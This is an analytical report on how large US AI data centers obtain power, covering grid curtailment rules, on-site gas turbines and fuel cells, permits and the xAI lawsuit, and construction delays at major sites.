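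Texas has made some curtailment compulsory. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, requires customers of 75 MW or more that connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets the grid operator, ERCOT, cut their supply during rolling blackouts. The law also calls for a program in which ERCOT pays large customers to reduce demand before an expected emergency, with at least a day's notice. The compulsory curtailment protects other customers but doesn't promise the data center a faster connection.

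PJM proposed a similar approach in the curtailment plan that FERC mostly rejected in October. According to PJM, new large loads without enough generation of their own would have had to cut their use before other customers. They would have been paid for this, but PJM would have stopped buying capacity to serve them starting with the 2029/30 capacity auction, according to the American Public Power Association.

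Several grid operators offer or propose a voluntary exchange of flexibility for speed:

| Offer | Main terms | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's interim process | More capacity for loads it can control, aimed at connections within two years | Introduced in 2022 |
| PG&E's Flex Connect, California | Faster access for some customers that limit their use | In use |
| SPP's conditional service | Non-firm supply for up to seven years | In use |
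| SPP's price-based service | Supply falls to zero when local prices exceed $25 per megawatt-hour | Proposed |
| PJM's interim and non-firm services | Earlier connection for customers that can cut their use within five minutes | Proposed for March 2027 |
| New York's tiers | Firm service, non-firm service, or no power from the grid | Proposed |

Norris and colleagues describe the ERCOT and PG&E programmes, and Holland & Knight describes the others. SPP's price-based service would suit few AI sites. Wholesale prices in neighbouring Texas are typically $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour, and if SPP's prices were similar, a site using the service would be off most of the time.

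Under PJM's terms, a customer that failed to follow one order to cut its use would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end the service. For a 1 GW site with no other supply, 120 days of idle equipment would cost about $2.5 billion, more than 100 times the $19 million a year that curtailment would cost. Developers who sign up will need dependable controls, and probably batteries or generators in case the software fails.

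FERC could have made such offers more uniform. The energy secretary had suggested studying flexible loads in as little as 60 days, but the commission left the details to the grid operators in its June orders, according to Latitude Media.

### How many months has flexibility saved?

No utility or developer appears to have published a measured figure for how much time a data center saves by smoothing or cutting its demand, so the best available numbers are limits and estimates. SPP's conditional service lasts up to seven years, so a customer whose grid upgrades took that long could start up to seven years early. A site that avoided waiting for a new transmission line could in theory save five to ten years. But it would save nothing if it also needed a substation transformer that arrived just as late, or if its area had no spare power at any hour.

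OpenAI's Georgia campus could become the first large test of whether flexible demand speeds up connection. Measuring the time saved will require knowing both when the campus opens and when Georgia Power could have provided all 3,200 MW as firm service.

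## Can a data center run on its own power plant?

A data center can run entirely on its own power plant, and a few large AI sites already do. On-site generation usually costs more than grid power but can start months or years sooner. About 2 GW of on-site generation was running at US data centers in mid-2026, out of about 90 GW that developers had announced, according to *Bypassing the Grid* by Thomas, who runs Cleanview, a company that sells data on energy projects. Most of the remaining capacity still needs some combination of generators, gas pipelines and air permits.

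### How xAI powered Colossus

xAI opened its Memphis site, Colossus 1, in 2024 without waiting for a grid connection. It rented 16 MW gas turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which also avoided the wait for new turbines to be built. The turbines travel on ordinary long-haul trucks and take a few weeks to set up. xAI also used 34 truck-mounted gas engines from VoltaGrid, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025).

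Engineers call this bridge power. The site runs on its own generators until the grid connection is ready, then keeps them as backup. xAI has since made that switch at Colossus 1, but running the site on turbines was harder than it expected. According to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), also for SemiAnalysis, the GPUs' power draw jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which strained the turbine shafts, so xAI added 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb the swings.

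For Colossus 2, xAI put the computers in Memphis, Tennessee, and the power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi let trailer-mounted turbines run for up to a year without an air permit. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines at Southaven by July 2026, more than double the number the company had acknowledged. The plant's capacity had reached about 1,775 MW. Thomas's 2 GW total may be slightly low, because it includes only 1,498 MW for both Colossus sites.

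Other companies are now copying xAI on a larger scale. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each. Google plans 930 MW of off-grid turbines at another site. In Ohio, the energy company Williams is building a 200 MW plant for Meta from 30 turbines and engines of four different models, apparently because those were the ones it could get in time.

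Estimates of future on-site power vary widely. Thomas expects 5 to 13 GW to be running by the end of 2027. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding equipment orders. The energy data company Enverus forecasts that on-site plants will serve 22.5 GW of US data center demand between 2026 and 2030, about 36% of the capacity added (Haubert 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*). Even with generous spare capacity, meeting that demand would take less than 40 GW of generators. If Enverus is right, about half of the equipment on order will arrive after 2030 or never run at a data center.

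### Types of power plant

An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to generate electricity on the ground. Industrial turbines work the same way but are designed for use on land, so they have simpler parts and run at lower temperatures. Reciprocating engines have pistons, like a car engine. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine.

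| Type | Size of one unit | Cost per kW | Lead time, late 2025 | Cold start to full power | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 5–10 minutes | 33–40% |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | 20 minutes | 33–40% |
| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | 10 minutes | About 40% |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install, after delivery | Not published | 49–57% |
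| Large combined cycle | About 400 MW per gas turbine | $2,000–2,500 | Several years, plus 2 to build | 30 minutes or more | Over 60% |

Most of these figures come from Pandey and colleagues. The combined-cycle cost is a rough estimate for recent US plants. The efficiency of the smaller turbines is derived from the claim that combined-cycle plants are 50 to 80% more efficient. The efficiency of the engines is derived from a Texas contract that supplies 150 million cubic feet of gas a day for about 750 MW.

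Turbine lead times have grown much longer since then. Holbrook and colleagues put the first free delivery slots after 2030, because utilities want the same machines. AI companies have turned to reciprocating engines because few utilities want them. SemiAnalysis counted 12 manufacturers with large data center orders in December 2025 and 22 by September 2026.

Solar panels with batteries need no gas and no air permit, but they take far more equipment. If the panels average a quarter of their rated output, a site that draws 1 GW around the clock needs 4 GW of them, which would cover roughly 100 square kilometres. It also needs 16 GWh of batteries to get through 16 hours of darkness. At $1,200 per kilowatt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the total is about $8 billion, and the site would still run short of power in cloudy weather or winter.

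The companies Crusoe and Redwood Materials have run a small data center on solar panels and used car batteries in Sparks, Nevada, since June 2025. It has 12 MW of panels and 63 MWh of batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that the data center was available 99.2% of the time over seven months.

Solar panels, batteries and fuel cells also have trouble with short circuits when they run without the grid. A breaker detects a short circuit by the surge in current. Engines and turbines can supply five to ten times their normal current during a short circuit, but the electronics in solar, battery and fuel cell systems limit it to about 1.2 to 2 times. An off-grid site that relies on these systems may need synchronous condensers, which are large spinning machines that supply the extra current.

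### How many spare generators does a site need?

The US grid supplies power about 99.93% of the time, which leaves about six hours a year without it. An off-grid site can only match that if it has spare generators. Suppose a site draws 1,000 MW and each generator is out of service 5% of the time, for repairs or maintenance. If the site needs k generators and installs n, the chance that enough are working is:

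P = Σ C(n, i) × 0.95^i × 0.05^(n−i), summed from i = k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i generators are working. The smallest n that reaches 99.93% depends heavily on the size of the generators:

| Generator | Needed to carry the load | Needed for 99.93% | Total capacity | Cost of capacity above 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 MW engine | 236 | 262 | 1,114 MW | $0.2 billion |
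| 30 MW aeroderivative turbine | 34 | 42 | 1,260 MW | $0.5 billion |
| 400 MW combined-cycle unit | 3 | 6 | 2,400 MW | $3 billion |

Large turbines use less fuel, but losing one removes 40% of the site's power. Small engines need less spare capacity but more maintenance. If each engine needs a minor service every 2,000 hours, the crew would do about three services a day.

The result for engines is close to the real design at Shackelford County, which has 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT power. Pandey and colleagues attribute most of this 64% excess to cooling and other overhead at peak. Only 10 to 17% is for redundancy.

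The calculation assumes that generators fail independently. If they all depend on one pipeline, a break in it stops every engine, however many spares the site has. To guard against that, the site needs a second gas supply, stored fuel or a grid connection. Some developers instead accept lower reliability, which training can tolerate more easily than inference. Holbrook and colleagues describe off-grid projects that plan for 99 to 99.9% reliability at first and another "nine" once they connect to the grid.

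### Is it worth paying more to start sooner?

SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a power plant for an off-grid site with 1 GW of IT power at about $5 billion. The estimate below uses that cost for a site that draws 1 GW in total, so it may overstate the expense:

| Yearly cost | On-site power | Grid power |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion plant, repaid over 15 years at 10% interest | $660 million | None |
| Gas at $4 per million British thermal units (BTU) | $300 million | None |
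| Maintenance at $15 per megawatt-hour | $130 million | None |
| Electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour | None | $700 million |
| **Total** | **$1,090 million** | **$700 million** |

On-site power costs about $390 million a year more than grid power. At 10% interest, 15 years of that extra cost is equivalent to paying about $3 billion at the start.

Estimates of what the site would earn vary by up to a factor of four. Pandey and colleagues use $10 to 12 billion a year per gigawatt for an AI cloud company. According to Asianet Newsable, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said a 1 GW facility costs $50 billion and can earn about $40 billion a year, so a three-month delay puts off $10 billion of revenue.

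Both sources benefit from making delay look expensive. SemiAnalysis sells data on on-site power and takes credit for predicting its growth. Huang sells the chips, and he gave his figure while launching a product meant to get them running sooner. At $40 billion per gigawatt a year, the 30 GW of AI data centers in late 2025 would have earned $1.2 trillion a year, far more than AI companies did. A new site that sells all its output could still earn $40 billion per gigawatt, because newer chips do more work per watt.

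The value of starting six months earlier also depends on when the company buys the chips. If it has already bought them, waiting leaves them idle, and it loses the revenue they would have earned minus the cost of electricity. If it would instead buy them six months later, waiting also saves six months of equipment costs, about $3.8 billion based on the cost of Meta's Temple site.

| Revenue per GW per year | Six months' revenue | Gain if the chips would sit idle | Gain if it would buy them later |
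|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 billion | $4.6 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $12 billion | $6 billion | $5.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| $40 billion | $20 billion | $19.6 billion | $15.8 billion |

On-site power easily repays its extra cost of $3 billion at Huang's revenue estimate, but at SemiAnalysis's estimates it does so only if the chips would otherwise sit idle. In that case, the break-even revenue is about $7 billion a year. If the company could delay buying the chips, it is about $14 billion, or about $10 billion if on-site power gives the site a two-year head start. Since a grid connection often takes years longer than a power plant, on-site power makes sense for most large AI sites even at the low end of the revenue estimates.

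Holbrook and colleagues now claim that inference can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, enough to pay for the power plant in about 20 days. That figure is far above even Huang's, but the case for on-site power doesn't depend on it.

Gas prices make little difference to the result. In this example, each extra dollar per million BTU adds about $75 million a year, so the price would have to rise by more than $13 to add $1 billion a year. After war broke out in Iran in 2026, Epoch AI concluded that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center expansion but probably wouldn't derail it. American sites have some protection because many oil wells also produce gas, so high oil prices encourage drilling that adds to the gas supply. Sites that rely on imported gas are more exposed.

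### Turbine orders and blades

GE Vernova, one of the three largest turbine makers, reported that its gas orders and reservations grew from 100 to 116 GW in the second quarter of 2026 (GE Vernova (2026)). MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026) reports that chief executive Scott Strazik said in December that the company was selling delivery slots for 2030 to 2032 and expected to be effectively sold out through 2032 by the end of 2027. New contracts cost 10 to 20% more than at the end of 2025.

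GE Vernova plans to produce 30 GW of gas turbines a year by 2030, but turbine blades are hard to make in larger numbers. They have to survive extreme heat, so manufacturers grow each one as a single crystal of nickel alloy. Four companies make most of the blades produced in the West, and they also make blades for jet engines. These companies lost money when earlier booms ended, which gives them reason to be cautious about building new factories. China also controls exports of some of the metals they need, such as yttrium.

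Reciprocating engines run cooler and are made mostly of ordinary iron, steel and aluminium, so their makers can expand more easily. INNIO, which makes the Jenbacher engines used in Texas, expects to go from 3.5 GW of engines a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030.

A developer in a hurry can buy someone else's place in the queue for turbines. In one such deal, the buyer paid 46% more than the original price once all costs were included. On $2 billion of turbines, that premium would be about $900 million, or roughly a month of revenue at $10 billion a year. But the plant would still need scarce transformers and switchgear.

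### Getting gas to Project Jupiter

Oracle is developing Project Jupiter in New Mexico to provide computing for OpenAI. It plans to run the campus on up to 2.45 GW of Bloom Energy fuel cells, which need a new gas pipeline. In March 2026 and again in July, the state's land commissioner refused to let the pipeline cross state land (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). The pipeline's developer, Energy Transfer, had to change the route, and the planned opening moved from August 2026 to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full supply in mid-2028.

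In September Oracle sent the campus developer a force majeure notice, a warning that events outside its control could cause delays. Oracle said the project was still on schedule, according to Asianet Newsable's *BE Stock Eyes Best Month Since April*. By October Oracle was considering trucking in compressed gas until the pipeline opened.

Trucked gas costs about four times as much as gas at a major pipeline hub, and one large trailer can fuel 100 MW for only about 40 minutes, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Force Majeure To Forced Haulage* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. Supplying 100 MW would take 36 trailers a day, and the full 2.45 GW would take almost 900. If hub gas costs $4 per million BTU, trucking would add about $70 million a year to the fuel bill for 100 MW of fuel cells. That extra cost is small compared with the $1 billion or more the computers could earn, so trucks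 can help a first phase open on time, but they can't realistically replace the pipeline.

### Air permits and the dispute near Memphis

US regulators base air permits on how much a plant could emit if it ran at full power all year. A gas plant that could emit 250 tons of any one pollutant a year usually needs a full federal-style review, with pollution controls, air modelling and public comment. Whether a plant needs this review often depends on its emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Even a well-controlled plant that emits 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour reaches 250 tons at about 259 MW. The threshold can be much lower in areas with poor air, such as Dallas and Houston, where it is 25 tons.

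Project Jupiter first proposed two turbine plants, each with an emissions cap just below the 250-ton threshold. New Mexico's regulator questioned whether it could enforce limits so close to the threshold, and the public submitted more than 7,000 comments. Oracle withdrew the plan in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which it said would cut nitrogen oxides by about 92% (Oracle, 2026). The new design still needs a permit. The state's supreme court paused the process in August and lifted the pause in September (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). The review was continuing in mid-November, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney's legal threats* (2026).

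Texas can be much faster. It approved a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in less than a month, for a fee of $900. President Trump signed a permitting law on 3 December 2026 (KSFR's *FEMA rejects New Mexico disaster request. Trump signs BAAJA bill, & more* (2026)). It set deadlines for federal environmental reviews, which could speed up pipeline approvals, but state and local agencies still issue most air permits.

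At Southaven, xAI ran its turbines before it had air permits. In April 2026 the civil rights group NAACP sued, saying that xAI had installed 27 turbines there without permits between August and December 2025. The lawsuit's supporters estimate that these turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, each year (CNA's *NAACP sues Musk's xAI, alleging illegal operation of gas turbines*). The nitrogen oxide estimate is more than 200 times what is expected from Project Jupiter's fuel cells per megawatt of capacity.

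Those figures are for the turbines' potential emissions and don't measure neighbours' actual exposure. The noise is easier to confirm. Residents told Gaffney that a $7 million sound wall had done little to stop a constant drone that kept children awake.

xAI argued that it had relied on Mississippi's view that turbines on trailers were mobile and therefore exempt. The US Justice Department supported xAI and said that shutting off the power would threaten national security. The court rejected the department's attempt to end the case on 19 October. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss it and ruled that the plant was not a mobile source, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

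The NAACP wants pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted every turbine as a separate violation, the maximum for 27 turbines would be about $1.2 billion a year. Courts often impose much less than the maximum, and 495 MW of turbines could support several billion dollars of revenue a year, so fines alone may not deter other companies. An order to stop the turbines would cost xAI far more. Mississippi has since approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines at the site. Other developers will find it harder to copy xAI's approach because a federal rule issued in January 2026 makes clear that even temporary turbines need permits.

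### Building beside an existing power plant

A developer can also put a data center next to a power plant that is already running, an arrangement called co-location. This avoids the wait for new turbines, but it takes electricity away from other customers unless the plant had power to spare. In May 2026 Texas approved a 760 MW data center beside a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. When the grid is short of power, the data center must cut its use or switch to backup so that the plant can return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

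In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to create new kinds of service for co-located sites. Previously, a customer could subtract any amount of on-site generation from its demand when PJM calculated its transmission charges. PJM will now limit this to 50 MW at each location, with some exceptions. Under the new services, a customer can reserve just the grid power it expects to need, rather than enough for its full demand. For example, a 1 GW data center beside an 800 MW plant could pay for 200 MW of firm service if it had equipment to stop it from drawing more when the plant failed.

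FERC upheld most of the order in June 2026, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation, and Large Load* (2026). PJM had asked to start the new services in June 2029. After FERC urged it to move faster, PJM proposed starting the interim and non-firm versions in March 2027.

### Nuclear restarts and small reactors

Nuclear plants emit no smog-forming pollution, but they will add little power for AI before about 2030. On schedules announced in 2025, Constellation aims to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 2027, with Microsoft as its customer. NextEra plans to reopen the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa in early 2029, with Google as its main customer. Together they would supply about 1.4 GW through the grid rather than directly to a data center.

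Small reactors will take longer to become available. In November 2026 US regulators issued a construction permit for four 80 MW reactors that X-energy and Dow plan to build at Dow's site in Seadrift, Texas, to supply a chemical plant, according to National Law Review's *What We Are Reading* (2026). A 1 GW data center would need 13 reactors of that size, not counting spares.

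## How fast are large AI sites being built, and how many are late?

The five largest known AI sites are all in the United States. Three have probably reached 1 GW of facility power, 16 to 29 months after crews began clearing the land, and the other two are still below 1 GW. Each of the three got there two to four months later than Epoch AI had forecast in November 2025. The claim in news reports that up to half of the US capacity planned for 2026 is delayed or cancelled comes from a forecast of delays worldwide, and most of the capacity counted in that forecast had no visible construction.

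### How Epoch AI dates a site

Epoch AI counts construction as starting when satellite images or permits show that crews are clearing the land. It assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then, Epoch AI uses a later date, once it finds evidence of both.

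Low-resolution images arrive about every three days and can show cleared land and new roofs. Sharper images, which show fans and generators, arrive less regularly. Epoch also uses company statements and sometimes infrared drone video that shows which buildings are giving off heat.

Epoch AI's power estimates can be well off for a single building. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, estimates of one building's facility power from six sources range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch first got an implausible 1.5 GW because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's buildings often have no visible outdoor cooling, so Epoch has to estimate their power from roofs, generators and permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method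 but not the details of how it reads the images.

Reported build times also depend on which date is counted as the start. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) says construction at New Carlisle, Indiana, began in September 2024 and reports seven buildings running within seven months. Epoch counts from February 2024, when land clearing began, and gets 16 months for the same seven buildings.

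Epoch's build times leave out buying the land, applying for a grid connection and getting permits. With those steps included, a project can take more than four years, according to the SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). A project stuck waiting for the grid may never start construction, in which case it never appears in Epoch's build times.

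### Forecasts and outcomes

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast when five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power:

| Site and chip owner | Land clearing | Time to first computers running | Forecast for 1 GW | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Amazon | February 2024 | 16 months | January 2026 | March 2026, after 25 months |
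| Colossus 2, xAI | February 2025 | 8 months | February 2026 | June 2026, after 16 months |
| Fayetteville, Microsoft | April 2023 | 30 months | March 2026 | 0.8 to 0.9 GW |
| Prometheus, Meta | April 2022 | 42 months | May 2026 | 0.8 to 0.9 GW |
| Abilene, Oracle | May 2024 | 16 months | July 2026 | About November 2026, after 29 months |

The outcomes are Epoch's estimates of IT power multiplied by Epoch's usual PUE, which is 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for xAI and Oracle. The ranges for Microsoft and Meta cover both PUEs.

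Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the New Carlisle site at 910 MW of IT power in March 2026, or about 1.1 GW in total. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* also reports that the site passed 1 GW that month, based on Cleanview's own satellite analysis. New Carlisle was the first site to reach a gigawatt, and it did so on grid power, without building its own power plant.

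Colossus 2 was built the fastest, but xAI started with an existing building and powered it with its own gas turbines in Mississippi. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site's power more than doubled between January and April 2026 and nearly doubled again by June. By late November it had 1,246 MW of IT power, the most of any known AI data center, according to Epoch AI.

The Fayetteville site fell short mostly in size. Microsoft's last two buildings there opened in June, but Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives the finished site only 636 MW of IT power and projects no further growth. The original forecast had called the site borderline.

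Prometheus has the longest delay. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* projects that the site will pass 1 GW between January and July 2027, 8 to 14 months late. Part of the delay comes from a change in what Epoch counts. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that in April 2026 Epoch removed five ordinary data centers and a tent from the site after an industry expert said they were not part of it.

As a group, the five sites reached 5 GW roughly four months late. The forecasts added up to at least 5 GW in July 2026, but the sites had about 4.3 GW then and passed 5 GW around the start of November.

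### Stargate Abilene

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion program to build data centers for OpenAI. The developer Crusoe puts up the buildings, and Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates its growth as follows:

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Crusoe's announcement and satellite images |
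| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | State filing and satellite images |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | Estimate |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | Oracle's statement to investors |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | Estimate from the pace of earlier buildings |

Crusoe's site already had a 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, which could power the first two buildings. The other six needed a new 1 GW substation, and Crusoe also built a gas plant.

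Permits show that Crusoe planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026. On 17 April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted both as running. Five days later, Oracle posted that only 200 MW was operational, and Epoch moved its estimate to late May. That may be too early, since Cleanview reported in June that neither building was online yet. Neither Crusoe nor Oracle appears to have explained the delay publicly. The gas plant looked complete by March, so a generator shortage is not an obvious cause.

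OpenAI and Oracle had also been discussing an expansion from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW of facility power since mid-2025, but dropped the plan in March 2026. Sightline Climate (2026), a company that sells energy data, reports that the talks failed over financing terms and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its needs. Winter weather in January had also damaged the liquid cooling and shut the site down for a few days, which raised concerns about Crusoe. Sightline's co-founder Mark Taylor says OpenAI preferred to put Nvidia's newer Rubin chips in a data center designed for them.

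Taylor counted the dropped expansion as the public cancellation his firm had predicted for 2026. But by April Microsoft had agreed to take the adjacent 900 MW site, so the capacity may still be built for a different customer.

Building this way has been expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants, while Cleanview puts a typical data center at $9 billion to $11 billion, excluding its computers.

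### Where the "half delayed or cancelled" claim comes from

The claim comes from Sightline's *Data center outlook*, published on 24 February 2026, in which Wang (2026) wrote that "it wouldn’t be surprising" if 30 to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 were delayed. Sightline tracks data centers above 50 MW announced worldwide since 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW of capacity, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no visible progress even though construction usually takes 12 to 18 months.

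"Planned" here means that a developer had announced that the capacity would open in 2026, and "delayed" means that it would not open by the end of that year. A slip from December to January therefore counts the same as a slip of three years. Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations, according to Latitude Media (2026).

Knuhtsen and colleagues trace the later version to a Bloomberg article of 1 April, which used Sightline's US figures and blamed a shortage of electrical equipment. Other outlets then turned the forecast into a claim about cancellations. TechSpot (2026), for example, wrote that 30 to 50% of the AI data centers planned for the US would be "delayed or canceled", but gave Sightline's worldwide figures of 140 projects and 16 GW.

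Even if Sightline is right about the delays, 2026 will be a record year. If half of the 16 GW is late, 8 GW will still open, a third more than the nearly 6 GW that opened in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

Sightline's figure for construction is probably too low. If only 5 GW was being built in February and construction takes at least a year, about 70% of the 16 GW would be late, not 30 to 50%. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. Epoch's estimates also suggest the figure is too low, since the five sites in the forecast table added nearly 3 GW of IT power between January and late November. Sightline leaves out projects announced before 2024, which may explain some of the difference.

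SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset, so it has an interest in making Sightline look careless. Its main evidence is that its forecast of how much cloud companies will have built for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months. The forecast could stay that stable even if developers missed their deadlines, because SemiAnalysis had already discounted the dates it didn't believe. SemiAnalysis also makes mistakes. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues expected no power at Project Jupiter in New Mexico until 2029, while Holbrook and colleagues, also writing for SemiAnalysis, expect the first gas power there in spring 2027.

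Other estimates of delay use different definitions:

| Estimate | Projects counted | What counts as late | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, for 2025 | 110 due that year worldwide | Missed the planned opening | 26%, and another 10% changed their dates |
| Sightline, for 2026 | About 140 worldwide | Not open by the end of the year | 30 to 50% of capacity, as a forecast |
| JLL, for 2025 | Not specified | Any delay | Over half |
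| SynMax, for 2026 | US AI sites under construction | More than three months behind | 40% at risk |

JLL, a property firm, uses its figure in the *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) to urge tenants to commit to space earlier. The Financial Times reported the result from SynMax, which analyses satellite images, and Tom's Hardware relayed that report in *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

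### How sites can be both fast and late

Epoch lists planned sites only if construction has begun and it thinks they have a good chance of being finished. Sightline's list includes projects that exist mainly as press releases. Latitude Media reported that developers of a quarter of the projects due in 2026 had not said how they would get electricity. Sightline found that developers who had secured power and equipment early were opening capacity quickly, and that delays were worst among smaller and newer companies.

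Knuhtsen and colleagues give examples of the weaker projects. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. APR Energy planned to start developing a 400 MW campus in early 2026 while still looking for a customer. Cloudburst, in San Marcos, Texas, promised 50 MW of its 1.2 GW campus for 2026, but some public trackers counted the whole campus as due that year.

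Such projects may make up much of the pipeline. Almost half of planned US capacity belongs to first-time developers, according to a Bloomberg column quoted in The Week's *Data centers*. Many of their requests to utilities are probably among the phantom requests that grid operators are trying to screen out.

The leading sites also run late, but by less time. Abilene went from cleared land to more than 1 GW in about two and a half years, four months later than Epoch had forecast.

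### Causes of delay

Meta's Prometheus site has the clearest case of finished buildings waiting for electricity. By the end of August 2026, 12 tents at its northern end looked complete, but none was running because the gas plants that will supply them were not ready. Epoch expected six to start by the end of November. It doesn't expect the other six, which would together add 154 MW of IT power, until mid-2028, when a third gas plant is due. Meta can wait until then to install the chips, so the delay doesn't have to leave billions of dollars of equipment idle.

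**Equipment and installation.** The cloud company Nebius and its developer, DataOne, aimed to finish the first 50 MW of a site in New Jersey in four months. Late deliveries added two months, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took longer still. Nebius had promised 100 MW by the end of 2025 but had about 25 MW by then. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 50 MW took 10 to 11 months, which is still fast for the industry.

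**Skilled labour.** At Abilene, thousands of people worked around the clock on the first two buildings. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists a shortage of skilled workers among the main threats to large projects. According to index.vn, executives also named it in the SynMax findings. These accounts don't give the number of months of delay the shortage has caused, so it is hard to compare with the other causes.

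**Permits.** The developer of the New Jersey site also plans to run it on 400 MW of ship engines, but has repeatedly failed to get an air permit. Cleanview says the review would take years if regulators classed the plant as a major source of pollution. Permit problems often combine with others. Core Scientific blamed delays at its campus in Denton, Texas, in turn on permits, a redesign for Nvidia's GB200 systems, bad weather and construction.

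**Local opposition.** The research firm Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, that were delayed or cancelled in the first quarter of 2026. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, according to Fortune (2026). At Epoch's cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, $130 billion would pay for about 3.4 GW of IT power. If the announced values cover only the buildings, which cost $12 billion per gigawatt, the same sum would cover nearly 11 GW.

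Most of this opposition affects projects that have not started construction. In San Marcos, Texas, the city council rejected a $1.5 billion campus for the second time, according to Uptime Institute (2026). By April, at least 12 states had bills to pause new data centers, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the pauses already in force covered places with few serious projects. The governor of Maine, where less than 5 MW was planned, vetoed the first statewide ban. Opposition therefore probably limits what can open in 2028 and later more than what opens in 2026. Developers are still proposing new sites at a historically high rate, with 84 plans above 100 MW in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026).

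**Finance and changing demand.** A customer can withdraw even when a site has power and a proven builder, as happened with the Abilene expansion. Many of the weaker projects never had financing.

### Assembling more of the site in a factory

A nearly finished building can take months to start running, even with power available. At Abilene, Building 3 appeared to have all its power and cooling equipment in mid-January 2026, but Epoch doesn't count it as running until late May. In that time, crews have to finish the interior, install and connect the racks, and test everything together.

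Nvidia wants to move much of this work into factories. Its DSX POD is a standard design that combines computers, networking, storage, power and cooling, which partners such as Dell, Vertiv and Foxconn would assemble and test before shipping. Nvidia aims to cut deployment at a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days, according to Asianet Newsable. Jensen Huang also gave a broader target of about one month, instead of four or five, for moving the equipment through the supply chain and starting to produce output.

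Both figures are company targets. Nvidia expects the first units in early 2027, so no customer has tested them yet. If Huang's target were met, a 1 GW site would start three to four months sooner. Idle equipment costs about $630 million a month, so that would save roughly $2 to 2.5 billion.

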